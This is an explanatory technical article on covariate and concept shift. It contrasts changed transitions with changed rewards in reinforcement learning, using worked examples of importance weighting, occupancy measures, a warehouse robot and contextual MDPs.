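# Covariate shift and concept shift in reinforcement learning: changed transitions compared with changed rewards

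## Dataset shift in supervised learning and the parts of a reinforcement learning problem

Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. It usually makes predictions worse, and the right fix depends on what changed. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples to predict a label from an input, researchers distinguish two kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. Concept shift is a change in the correct label for a given input.

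Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn reward over time. Moving the agent to a new map changes where its actions lead, and giving it a new objective changes what earns reward. People often equate the first change with covariate shift and the second with concept shift. Evaluating this comparison requires exact definitions from supervised learning and reinforcement learning.

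### Covariate shift and concept shift

Write x for the input and y for the label. The joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting a certain input together with a certain label, splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

The factor p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) describes how likely each label is for a given input.

Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. The name comes from statistics, where "covariate" means an input variable. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) traces the formal assumption to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The pictures look different, but those of cats should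 still be labeled "cat".

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), also called concept drift when it happens over time. The same chapter's example is American names for soft drinks, which vary by region. A translation system that learned the word "pop" in one state will produce the wrong word in a state where people say "soda", though the drink is identical.

Definitions of concept shift vary somewhat. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), for instance, uses the term only for cases in which p(x) stays fixed. The looser definition, any change in p(y | x), is more useful here because it includes cases where both shifts occur together, as they generally do in practice. A third type, label shift, is defined using the opposite factorization, p(y) p(x | y). The label frequencies p(y) change while the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x | y), stays the same, as when a disease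 becomes more common but its symptoms do not change.

### Reusing old labels under covariate shift

Labels are often expensive, since someone has to look at each picture or follow up each patient. Under covariate shift the old labels are still correct, and the trouble is only that the old data contain the inputs in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions. It multiplies the loss on each old example (the penalty for a wrong prediction) by the ratio

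w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

so that inputs more common in the new setting count for more. The justification takes two lines. Averaged over the old data, the weighted loss is the sum over all x and y of

p_old(x) p(y | x) × [p_new(x) / p_old(x)] × loss = p_new(x) p(y | x) × loss

and the right-hand side, summed, is the average loss in the new setting. The old input frequencies cancel. The step works only because the same p(y | x) holds in both settings, which is the covariate shift assumption.

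Suppose the old data are 100 labelled pictures, 80 photographs and 20 cartoons, and a classifier gets 4 of the photographs and 8 of the cartoons wrong. Its error rate is 12%. In the new setting, 20% of pictures are photographs and 80% are cartoons. The weight of a photograph is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and that of a cartoon is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted count of mistakes is 4 × 0.25 + 8 × 4 = 33, so the estimated error rate in the new setting is 33%. This estimate uses the share of cartoons among the new pictures but none of their labels. The same weights can be used in training, so that a mistake on a cartoon counts 16 times as much as a mistake on a photograph.

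Real inputs rarely fall into two distinct groups, so the ratio has to be estimated. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a simple way to do this, which is to mix equal numbers of old and new inputs, without their labels, and train a second classifier to tell which set each one came from. If that classifier gives an input an 80% chance of being new, the input's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4, the same as for the cartoons above.

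All of this depends on a coverage condition, which is that every input that can occur in the new setting had some chance of occurring in the old one. If the old data contained no cartoons, the formula would put infinite weight on examples that do not exist. The chapter describes a startup that had a similar problem while developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the startup took its healthy samples from university students. The two groups were easy to tell apart, but they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. The data included no healthy older men, whom the test would have to clear, and no standard correction could make up for their absence.

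Thin coverage is nearly as bad. If the old data had held 99 photographs and one cartoon, that cartoon would carry a weight of 80. The estimated error rate would be about 81% if the classifier got the cartoon wrong and about 1% if it got it right, when the true figure is 33%. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that a handful of examples, or even one, can dominate the result, and that the usual guarantees need the average squared weight to be finite, which often fails in practice. One remedy that Kimura and Hino describe is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample but also biases it. With a power of one half, the weights in the first example become 0.5 and 2, and the estimate drops to 18%.

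Lack of coverage also creates a problem for the definitions themselves. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that p_old(y | x) has no determinate value at inputs that never occurred in the old setting, so one cannot tell from the distributions alone whether the rule changed there. They pair old inputs with nearby new ones and compare the labels across each pair. This gives a well-defined number, but it depends on what one counts as "nearby".

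### Why concept shift needs new labels

Importance weighting does not correct for concept shift. Suppose the 100 pictures keep the same mix of photographs and cartoons, but everyone now calls cats "dogs" and dogs "cats". Every weight equals 1, so the method still gives an error rate of 12%, although the real rate is now 88%. Unlabelled pictures cannot reveal the swap, because the pictures are the same as before.

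Someone therefore has to collect new labels, and the number needed depends on the size of the change. If the task changes from separating cats and dogs to separating white animals and black ones, there is little hope of doing much better than starting from scratch, according to *Environment and Distribution Shift*. More often the rule changes slowly, and a few more training steps on recent data are enough.

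Real cases tend to mix the two shifts. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, consider a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. It trained on people in West Virginia, with an accuracy of 70%, and reached only 61% in Maryland. Their method splits such a drop into three parts, using the kinds of people common to both states as a bridge:

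- Maryland may have more of the people whom the model already found hard to predict in West Virginia. Reweighting the old data can help with this part.
- People with the same demographics may have different chances of employment in the two states. This is concept shift, and it calls for new labels from Maryland or for an additional input that makes the rule stable again.
- Maryland may have kinds of people who were rare or absent in West Virginia. This is covariate shift, but with poor coverage, and it too calls for new labels.

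The rule that covariate shift needs only unlabelled inputs, while concept shift needs labels, applies only where the old data cover the new inputs.

Correctly identifying the type of shift helps in choosing a remedy. In an experiment in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024), the mean squared error of a model's position predictions rose from 0.17 to 0.885 under one shift and to 0.771 under another. Retraining on all the data with equal weight helped somewhat. Replacing the sensor helped most when the sensor had degraded, and retraining with extra weight on recent samples helped most when the environment had changed.

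### The parts of a Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) lists six parts of an MDP, given below for an agent finding its way around a grid.

- The states are the situations the agent can be in, here its location.
- The actions are its options in each state, here a step north, south, east or west.
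- The transition function P(s' | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s'. The map belongs here: a wall is a set of transitions with probability zero.
- The reward function R(s, a, s') gives the number the agent receives for that step, here 1 for arriving at the goal and 0 otherwise.
- The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much less a later reward is worth than an immediate one.
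- The start-state distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state.

An episode begins in a state drawn from the start-state distribution. The agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state, and the cycle repeats. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next.

Many texts write the reward as r(s, a), which is R(s, a, s') averaged over next states drawn from P. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the two forms as interchangeable, which they are as long as the transitions don't change. Suppose a step towards the goal succeeds 90% of the time on a dry floor and 50% of the time on a wet one, and the reward for arriving is 1 on both. R is the same on both floors, but r(s, a) falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so a pure change in transitions looks like a change in rewards as well.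 To keep the two separate, a reward change below means a change in R(s, a, s').

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may be random, in which case π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

On the grid, an agent that takes d unrewarded steps before the step that reaches the goal earns a return of γ^d. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.73 for d = 3 and 0.35 for d = 10, so discounting alone makes short routes better than long ones. Discounting also keeps the return finite. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

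Two functions measure how good a policy is. The value V^π(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when it first takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The Bellman equations link the two:

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)

Q^π(s, a) = Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) [R(s, a, s') + γ V^π(s')]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent is in a cell next to the goal, and that after its next action it always takes the shortest route. Stepping into the goal has an action value of 1. Stepping away earns no immediate reward and leads to a cell two steps from the goal, whose value is 0.9, so its action value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

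An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value. Every discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state and depends only on the current state. In each state, it takes an action with the greatest optimal action value. Jamieson, in lecture slides for a University of Washington course, calls this surprising, since the alternatives include every policy that uses the whole history. Such a policy therefore remains optimal if the start state changes but the transitions and rewards do not. Changing P or R can make it suboptimal, because both appear in the equation for Q.

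If the agent's designers know P and R, finding an optimal policy requires only computation. Jamieson contrasts this with the case where P and R are unknown and the agent must interact with its environment to learn what its actions lead to.

### An agent without a fixed set of labelled inputs

This interaction makes the supervised definitions hard to carry over. A photograph classifier's guesses have no effect on which picture comes next. In control problems, however, the environment's response depends on what happened before. The textbook chapter *Considering the Environment* gives the example of a coffee boiler's controller, which will read different temperatures depending on whether it has been heating the water.

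Some researchers apply the supervised terms anyway. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) takes the number of vehicles in each lane as the input to a traffic-signal controller and describes a change in traffic volume as a possible covariate shift. This description is reasonable but incomplete, because the queues in the lanes also depend on the signals the controller sets. A better controller would produce a different p(x) on the same roads with the same traffic.

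The counterpart of the label is even harder to identify. The agent receives a reward for the action it took, rather than being told the correct action for each state. Whether another action would have been better depends, through Q, on transitions and rewards many steps ahead. If someone closes a door in a building, a robot there will pass through different rooms, which resembles covariate shift. The best move from a corridor it has always used may also change, which resembles concept shift, even though the reward is the same.

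## What counts as the input and the label in reinforcement learning

Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on what we treat as the input and the label. Reinforcement learning allows several reasonable choices, because an agent may learn to predict rewards, next states, action values or the best action. The choice is easiest when the agent's actions don't affect what it encounters next.

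### One-step problems

A contextual bandit is a reinforcement learning problem in which every episode lasts one step. The agent observes a context, such as a patient's medical record, picks an action, such as a treatment, and receives a reward for that action only. Its choice doesn't affect which patient comes next. In MDP terms, the context is the state.

The distinction between covariate shift and concept shift in supervised learning carries over exactly to contextual bandits, with contexts as inputs and rewards as labels. *Self-Tuning Bandits over Unknown Covariate-Shifts* (2020) illustrates covariate shift with a medical example in which the mix of patients changes, but their biometrics and medical histories still predict how a treatment will turn out. In concept shift, the same kind of patient responds differently to the same treatment, for instance because a bacterium has become resistant.

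The reward depends on the action as well as the context, so *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats the two together as the input. The probability of a context x and an action a is p(x) π(a | x), which changes if different patients arrive (a context shift) or if the clinic prescribes differently (a policy shift). Both are covariate shift as long as p(r | x, a), the distribution of the reward for a given context and action, stays the same.

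Suppose a clinic treats 80 younger and 20 older patients and tosses a coin to choose between a drug and physiotherapy. Of the 40 younger patients on the drug, 32 recover, and of the 10 older ones, 3 do. A clinic in another town, where 20% of patients are younger and 80% older, wants to know what would happen if it gave everyone the drug. Importance weighting works here as before, with one weight for each pair of context and action:

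younger patient, drug: (0.2 × 1) / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.5

older patient, drug: (0.8 × 1) / (0.2 × 0.5) = 8

The estimated recovery rate, corrected for both the different patients and the different policy, is (32 × 0.5 + 3 × 8) / 100 = 40%. Patients on physiotherapy get a weight of 0 because the new policy never prescribes it.

Neither shift changes the right treatment for a given patient. Suppose physiotherapy cures 60% of younger patients and 50% of older ones, while the drug cures 80% and 30%. The drug is better for younger patients and physiotherapy for older ones in both towns. A covariate shift can still change which policy is best if the choice of policies is limited. If a clinic has to treat everyone the same way, the drug is better in the first town (70% cured, against 58%) and physiotherapy in the second (52% against 40%). The same can happen with learned policies that are too simple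 to choose the right action in every context.

Large weights make such estimates unreliable, as they do in supervised learning. Guo and colleagues instead fit a reward model that relies less on the data where coverage is thin. Its prediction for a pair depends on the ratio of the pair's old probability to its new one. As the ratio approaches zero, the predicted mean and variance return to defaults chosen in advance. This avoids overconfidence about pairs missing from the old data, although it adds no information about them. In tests under 1,260 conditions, the method did better than existing ones in over 90% of the 360 cases with a policy shift alone and over 72% of the cases that could also include a context shift.

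Concept shift calls for a different approach, because without new rewards one cannot measure the change and can only prepare for a range of possible changes. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) develops such an approach for cases like advertising, where the customers stay much the same but their behaviour evolves. The method picks the policy with the best worst-case average reward over all reward distributions within a distance δ of the old one, where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If a treatment used to cure 80% of patients, a δ of about 0.105 covers every true rate down to 60%. Earlier methods let the contexts and the rewards shift together, so they also guarded against changes in the contexts, which one can usually measure directly. The new method's guarantee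 depends on a suitable choice of δ, which the old data do not determine.

### How transitions affect which states an agent visits

In a bandit, the environment alone determines which contexts arrive. In a problem with more than one step, the states an agent visits also depend on the transitions and on its policy. Occupancy measures how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted.

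Write μ for the start-state distribution, as a row of probabilities with one entry per state. Let P^π be the table whose entry in row s and column s' is the probability of moving from s to s' in one step under the policy π:

P^π(s, s') = Σ_a π(a | s) P(s' | s, a)

Multiplying μ by P^π gives the distribution of states after one step, and multiplying it t times gives the distribution after t steps, μ(P^π)^t. The occupancy d adds up these distributions, giving each a weight of γ^t. Cheng, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning*, scale the sum by 1 − γ:

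d = (1 − γ) [μ + γ μP^π + γ² μ(P^π)² + …]

Each term is the previous one multiplied by γP^π. The terms after the first therefore add up to γ d P^π, which gives

d = (1 − γ) μ + γ d P^π

Moving the last term to the left gives d(I − γP^π) = (1 − γ) μ, where I is the identity matrix, and so

d = (1 − γ) μ (I − γP^π)^(-1)

The inverse exists because γ is less than 1 and the series converges. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (2026) gives a short proof that d is a probability distribution. Its entries are non-negative because every term of the series is a product of non-negative numbers. Each row of P^π sums to 1, so the entries of μ(P^π)^t also sum to 1. The discounted total is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the entries of d sum to 1.

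Discounting gives states near the start more weight in the occupancy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) has an example about when to replace a machine. If the machine starts in the good state, the optimal policy's occupancy for that state is 0.690, although in the long run the machine spends 0.667 of its time there.

The formula for d contains the start states, the transitions and the policy, but no rewards. If the policy stays fixed, a reward change cannot move the visited states at all. A transition change generally does move them, unless it affects only states that the policy never reaches. This is the true part of the shorthand that equates a new map with covariate shift. The expected return depends on both d and the rewards:

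expected return = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a | s) r(s, a)

However, covariate shift also requires the labels to stay the same, and occupancy describes only the inputs.

### A warehouse with two shelves

A robot starts each episode at a junction in a warehouse, where Left leads to shelf A and Right leads to shelf B. The robot's state is its position. Moving to a shelf gives no reward. On the second step the robot picks up an item, which gives a reward of 10 at shelf A and 6 at shelf B, and the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, going Left has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going Right has a value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so Left is the better action.

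In the map change, someone swaps the two entrances, so that Left leads to shelf B and Right to shelf A, but each shelf gives the same reward as before. In the reward change, the entrances stay as they were and the reward at shelf B becomes 20.

| | Original warehouse | Entrances swapped | Shelf B pays 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Left | 9 | 5.4 | 9 |
| Value of Right | 5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| Best action at the junction | Left | Right | Right |
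| Shelf reached by always going Left | A | B | A |

Either change alone makes Right the best action at the junction. If the input is the robot's position and the label is the best action there, both changes are concept shift, because the label for the junction changes from Left to Right.

The map change also shifts the distribution of inputs. If the end of the episode counts as a state that the robot never leaves, a robot that always goes Left originally has an occupancy of 0.1 for the junction, 0.09 for shelf A, 0 for shelf B and 0.81 for the end. After the swap, shelf A has 0 and shelf B has 0.09. The reward change leaves all four original figures the same. The junction's occupancy is 0.1 in every case, so importance weighting would not change the junction's weight in the old data, even though its label is now wrong.

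The reward comes on the second step so that the swap changes only the value of the state that Left leads to. The immediate reward for going Left stays at zero.

Not every change has this effect. If both shelves had paid 10, swapping the entrances would not have changed the value of either action. If shelf B's payment had risen from 6 to 8, the value of Right would have risen to 7.2, but Left would still have been best. That would be concept shift for a learned action value but no shift for the optimal policy.

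### Which learned object has changed

The type of shift therefore depends on what the agent has learned to predict. A reward model predicts the reward of a step, and a transition model predicts the next state. The table also includes the optimal policy and the optimal Q-function, which gives the value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards. A change marked "can be" concept shift alters the labels in some cases but not in others.

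| Learned object | Input | Label | Start-state change | Transition change | Reward change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | State, action and next state | Reward | Covariate shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
| Transition model | State and action | Next state | Covariate shift | Concept shift, usually with covariate shift | No shift while the policy stays the same, covariate shift if the policy changes |
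| Optimal Q-function | State and action | Optimal action value | Covariate shift | Can be concept shift, usually with covariate shift | Can be concept shift |
| Optimal policy | State | Best action | Covariate shift | Can be concept shift, usually with covariate shift | Can be concept shift |

The shorthand is accurate for a reward model that predicts R(s, a, s') rather than the average reward r(s, a). If the model has learned that shelf A gives a reward of 10 and shelf B gives 6, it is still correct after the swap, though it predicts one reward more often and the other less. Once the reward for shelf B changes to 20, the model's prediction for that shelf is wrong.

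The shorthand is backwards for the transition model. The swap makes its prediction that Left leads to shelf A wrong, while the reward change leaves that prediction correct. The reward change can still affect the model indirectly, because once the robot starts going Right to collect the 20, more of the model's inputs come from that side of the warehouse.

The Q-function and the optimal policy depend on both transitions and rewards. Swapping the entrances makes both action values at the junction wrong but leaves the values of picking up at each shelf correct. Raising shelf B's payment makes the values of going Right and of picking up at B wrong and leaves the other two correct. Neither change is pure covariate shift in this example.

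Changing the start state is pure covariate shift for every row, because none of the correct answers change. If the robot begins at shelf B, the shelf still gives a reward of 6, the doors still lead to the same places, and the best action at the junction is still Left. However, a robot that has never been to shelf B may perform badly there for lack of coverage.

People who call a new map "covariate shift" are therefore implicitly treating the reward as the label. This makes sense for someone maintaining a reward model, but it is misleading for someone deploying a trained policy, because it suggests that the old choices are still right and only need reweighting.

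### Shift that comes from the agent's own policy

The matrix P^π depends on both the policy and the transitions, so changing an agent's policy changes which states it visits, even if the start states, transitions and rewards stay the same. This policy-induced shift is especially important when an agent learns from another agent's experience.

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on a fixed set of recorded experience. The policy that produced the records is called the behaviour policy. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, a learned policy can improve on the behaviour policy only by differing from it, so its visits will necessarily be distributed differently.

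The following example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the warehouse robot first drives along a corridor to the junction, and that every recorded trip turned Left. A common method, Q-learning, updates its estimate for each recorded step towards the target

r + γ max_a' Q(s', a')

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action according to the current estimates. The correct target for driving along the corridor is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. But computing the maximum requires a value for turning Right, which the records do not contain. If the Q-function happens to estimate it at 15, the target for the corridor becomes 13.5 and the robot plans to turn Right. An estimate of 2 would have done no harm. The maximum selects overestimates, so the errors do not average out.

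*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) traces the difficulty to this term, the value of an action missing from the data. A robot that could experiment would turn Right, find that the action was worth 5.4 and correct its estimate. Offline, it cannot make this correction, and errors in one value spread to the values of earlier steps. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most methods respond conservatively, by keeping the new policy close to the recorded actions or assuming low values for actions outside the data.

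The true value of turning Right doesn't depend on whether the data includes that action. For the optimal Q-function, policy-induced shift is therefore covariate shift, though in this case the data doesn't cover turning Right at all. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) use this interpretation in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* to study how value estimates behave. They assume that the average label for each input stays fixed while the input distribution changes, and that no input becomes more than C times as common as it was.

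They show that even this restricted kind of shift can cause errors that more data won't remove if the model cannot represent the true function exactly. Suppose one predictor is off by 0.1 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 0.01. A second predictor is perfect on 95% of the old inputs and off by about 0.45 on the other 5%, which also gives a mean squared error of 0.01. If the second predictor's error were even slightly lower, ordinary regression would select it, however much data it had. If a new policy visits only the inputs in the 5%, then C is 20 and the second predictor's mean squared error rises to 0.2, while the first predictor's stays at 0.01.

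As a remedy, Amortila and colleagues propose comparing two predictors only on inputs where they disagree by more than a threshold. In this example, a threshold of 0.3 would exclude the 95% of inputs on which the second predictor is slightly better and leave the 5% on which it is much worse, so the method would choose the first. With enough data, the method's error no longer grows with C. But it still requires C to be finite, so it could not supply a value for the Right turn that nobody recorded.

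A similar problem arises in imitation learning. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a model learns to copy an expert from pairs of states and actions. According to *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this largely prevents distributional shift but often cannot do better than the policy that supplied the data. Some shift can remain because the copy is imperfect. If the model departs from the expert's choice on 1% of steps, independently each time, its chance of completing 100 steps without a departure is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A single departure may take it to a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow. The action the expert would choose in that state has not changed, so this too is covariate shift with poor coverage.

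A policy change affects only the inputs, except in the many methods that estimate the value of the agent's current policy rather than the optimal one. In the warehouse with a corridor, driving to the junction is worth 8.1 if the robot then turns Left, but 0.9 × 5.4 = 4.86 if it then turns Right. Changing what the robot does at the junction therefore changes the correct value of the step before it. For this kind of Q-function, the agent's own learning produces concept shift even when the environment stays the same.

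### Classifying shifts by their cause

Since the same change can be covariate shift for one learned object and concept shift for another, some researchers instead classify changes by where they originate. In *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues (2021) proposed assigning each disturbance to the MDP's states, actions, rewards, transitions or start-state distribution. They argued that terms such as "distributional shift" and "robustness" can be interpreted in too many ways in reinforcement learning to isolate particular safety problems.

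Haider and colleagues also use a warehouse example, in which an automated vehicle has to reach a destination without colliding with anything. The hazards missing from its training include workers, other robots, a changed layout, multiple goals, an unusual starting position, malfunctions and noisy sensors. Haider and colleagues trace each hazard to one or two parts of the MDP. This classification covers several problems that the shorthand leaves out, such as a new starting position or a faulty sensor. An engineer cannot use it to tell which trained models are still correct, and Haider and colleagues treat detecting and responding to a disturbance as a separate problem.

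Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a more detailed scheme, which they posted in June 2026 and revised that November. It divides a single step of interaction into five components, each of which can change:

- The initial-state distribution determines the situation in which an episode begins, including the position of the agent and the objects around it.
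- The observation mechanism determines what the agent perceives in a given state. Moving a camera changes this component.
- The policy implementation is the way a trained policy produces actions in practice. Running a neural network with less precise arithmetic can change the action it selects.
- The transition dynamics determine the next state, and include physical properties such as mass and friction.
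- The reward mechanism determines the reward for a given state, action and next state.

A second part of the scheme records when the change happens: between training and evaluation, during continued learning, or both.

Wibowo and colleagues keep these causes apart from their effects. They count differences in the states visited, the paths taken and the returns earned as effects, since several different causes can produce them. One existing definition, by Luo and colleagues, compares the probability of a path before and after a change by multiplying two ratios at each step:

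[P_new(s' | s, a) / P_old(s' | s, a)] × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)]

This separates the transitions from the policy. It does not show whether the policy ratio changed because of a new observation mechanism, less precise arithmetic or ordinary learning. A reward change does not appear in it at all while the policy stays fixed. A change can also be undetectable in the observed data. For example, if episodes start in different places and the sensors change in a way that compensates, the agent's observations may have the same distribution as before.

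The scheme describes what happened to the environment and the agent's machinery, while the supervised terms describe whether a particular set of old labels still applies, so neither can replace the other. This difference matters for policy-induced shift. The current version of the scheme does not count ordinary policy updates as distributional shift. It also excludes the gap between a recorded dataset and the states a newly learned policy visits, which Wibowo and colleagues leave to future work. For a Q-function trained on the dataset, that gap is a clear case of covariate shift.

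The scheme differs most from the shorthand in how it treats maps and goals. When Wibowo and colleagues classify existing experiments, they count a new maze layout as a change in the initial-state distribution if the layout is set at the start of an episode. They also put experiments that move a target but keep the same reward rule in this category. They count a change in a pendulum's mass or in friction as a change in the transition dynamics.

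A full description of the state can include the positions of the walls and the target. The rules "the agent stops at a wall" and "reaching the target earns a reward" then stay the same in every maze, and a new maze is a new starting state to which they apply. This holds whether or not the agent can see the walls, because what it perceives is part of the observation mechanism.

An earlier version of the paper classified these cases differently. It listed a changed layout under transition dynamics, and its example of a transition change moved both the obstacles and the goal. It also explicitly compared reinforcement learning to supervised learning, with the state and observation as the input and everything that followed (the action, the next state and the reward) as the label. Under that definition, transition changes and reward changes are both concept shift.

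The swapped entrances show why both classifications are defensible. If the state is only the robot's position, as in the example above, the same state and action now lead somewhere else, so the swap changes the transition function. If the state also records which door leads to which shelf, the robot starts in a different state and the transition function stays the same.

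## When a new map or a new goal is a new input rather than a new rule

Researchers use contextual MDPs to describe features, such as the arrangement of the warehouse entrances, that may or may not be part of the state. A contextual MDP is a family of MDPs that share states and actions, where a variable called the context determines the transitions, rewards, start states or observations.

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced the idea in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* with the example of a website. The website may not know a visitor's age and location, which stay the same throughout the visit and affect which links the visitor clicks.

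*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the context part of the state. Write s for the ordinary state, such as the robot's position, and c for the context, such as the map. The full state is the pair (s, c), and its start distribution is

p(s, c) = p(c) p(s | c)

The context c, which identifies the map, stays fixed throughout an episode. A single transition function p(s' | s, a, c) covers every map, so a new map changes only p(c), and therefore only the distribution of start states. This is covariate shift for everything the agent learns, provided the agent observes c.

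Suppose the warehouse puts up a sign at the junction that shows which door leads to which shelf. In the robot's old records, the entrances are in their original places on 90% of days and swapped on 10%. Next month they will be in their original places on 20% of days and swapped on 80%. When the sign shows the original arrangement, Left leads to shelf A in both months, so the old records are still correct and only their proportions are wrong. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by giving each record from a swapped day a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8 and each record from an original day a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

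### When the agent cannot see the map

Without the sign, the robot has to predict the next state from s and a alone. The probability that the next state is s' and the context is c is p(c | s, a) p(s' | s, a, c). Adding this up over all contexts gives

p(s' | s, a) = Σ_c p(c | s, a) p(s' | s, a, c)

The last factor, the large transition function, is the same in both months, but the weights p(c | s, a) are different, so the left-hand side can change even though no map has changed. If the robot tried the doors at random, the probability that Left leads to shelf A was 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 in the old records. Next month it will be 0.2. The same input has a different label distribution, which is concept shift. The shift affects only the states and actions for which the maps differ, so it doesn't affect picking up an item at shelf A, which ends the episode on either map.

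The best action changes too. In the old month, always going Left has an average value of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5.4 = 8.64, against 5.76 for Right. In the new month, Left averages 6.12 and Right 8.28. A robot that can read the sign earns 9 every day in both months.

The weights also depend on who collected the data. By Bayes' rule,

p(c | s, a) ∝ p(c) p(s | c) π(a | s, c)

where π is the policy that produced the records. Suppose a human driver who could see the sign produced them and always drove to shelf A. The driver turned Left only on ordinary days and Right only on days with swapped entrances. In the records, both doors lead to shelf A every time. A robot that learns from these records without the sign will expect to reach shelf A through either door. If it then always turns Right, it will get there on only 10% of days, even if the warehouse stays exactly as it was.

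*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) describes a problem in which a hidden context influences both the recorded actions and their results. A change of policy is normally covariate shift for a transition model, but it can be concept shift when there is such a context.

### Goals as inputs

The same reasoning applies to rewards. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), takes both the state and the goal as inputs. An instruction-following policy does the same with the goal expressed in words. A new goal is then a new input, and the correct action for any state and goal stays the same.

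Suppose the robot receives a ticket each morning showing the reward for shelf B, which is either 6 or 20, while the reward for shelf A is always 10. The ticket and the sign together give four cases.

| Sign | Price for shelf B | Value of Left | Value of Right | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 9 | 5.4 | Left |
| Original | 20 | 9 | 18 | Right |
| Swapped | 6 | 5.4 | 9 | Right |
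| Swapped | 20 | 18 | 9 | Left |

A robot that can see the sign and the ticket needs only this one table, whichever cases become more common. Without the ticket, it can learn only an average reward. If the entrances are in their original places and shelf B gives a reward of 20 on half the days, its average reward is 13 and the robot should go Right. If the share falls to one day in ten, the average is 7.4 and the robot should go Left, so the hidden change of goal has changed the label at the junction.

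Concept shift can still occur when the agent is shown its goal. If the warehouse raised its prices but kept printing the old tickets, the agent would receive a different reward for the same ticket.

Real tasks usually mix visible and hidden contexts. In the survey's example, a self-driving car must be given its destination, which determines the reward, but it may have to infer how slippery the road is, which affects the transitions.

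### Levels, roads and cameras

In a procedurally generated game, a program builds each level from a number called a seed. Researchers use Procgen, a set of 16 such games, to test whether agents can play levels they have never seen. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) points out that all levels share the same transition dynamics and rewards. The agent never sees the seed, but it doesn't need to when the screen shows the layout. In that case, a new level is covariate shift.

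New road layouts are a similar case. Wibowo and colleagues treat them as part of the start state and report results for seven methods in CARLA, a driving simulator. The methods were trained on highways and tested on roads with roundabouts, narrow stretches and tunnels. Six of the seven lost more than 80% of their return, and the seventh lost 58%. These figures are approximate because the training scores come from published graphs. Covariate shift can therefore be very damaging when training never covered anything like the new inputs.

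An agent's inputs can greatly affect how well it drives on a new map. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026) trained racing policies on one circuit per vehicle platform and gave them the vehicle's local state and the next stretch of the racing line, but no track coordinates. On two circuits they had never driven, the policies beat a baseline controller by 56% to 69%. This is plausible because, with these inputs, a stretch of a new circuit can look much like one from training.

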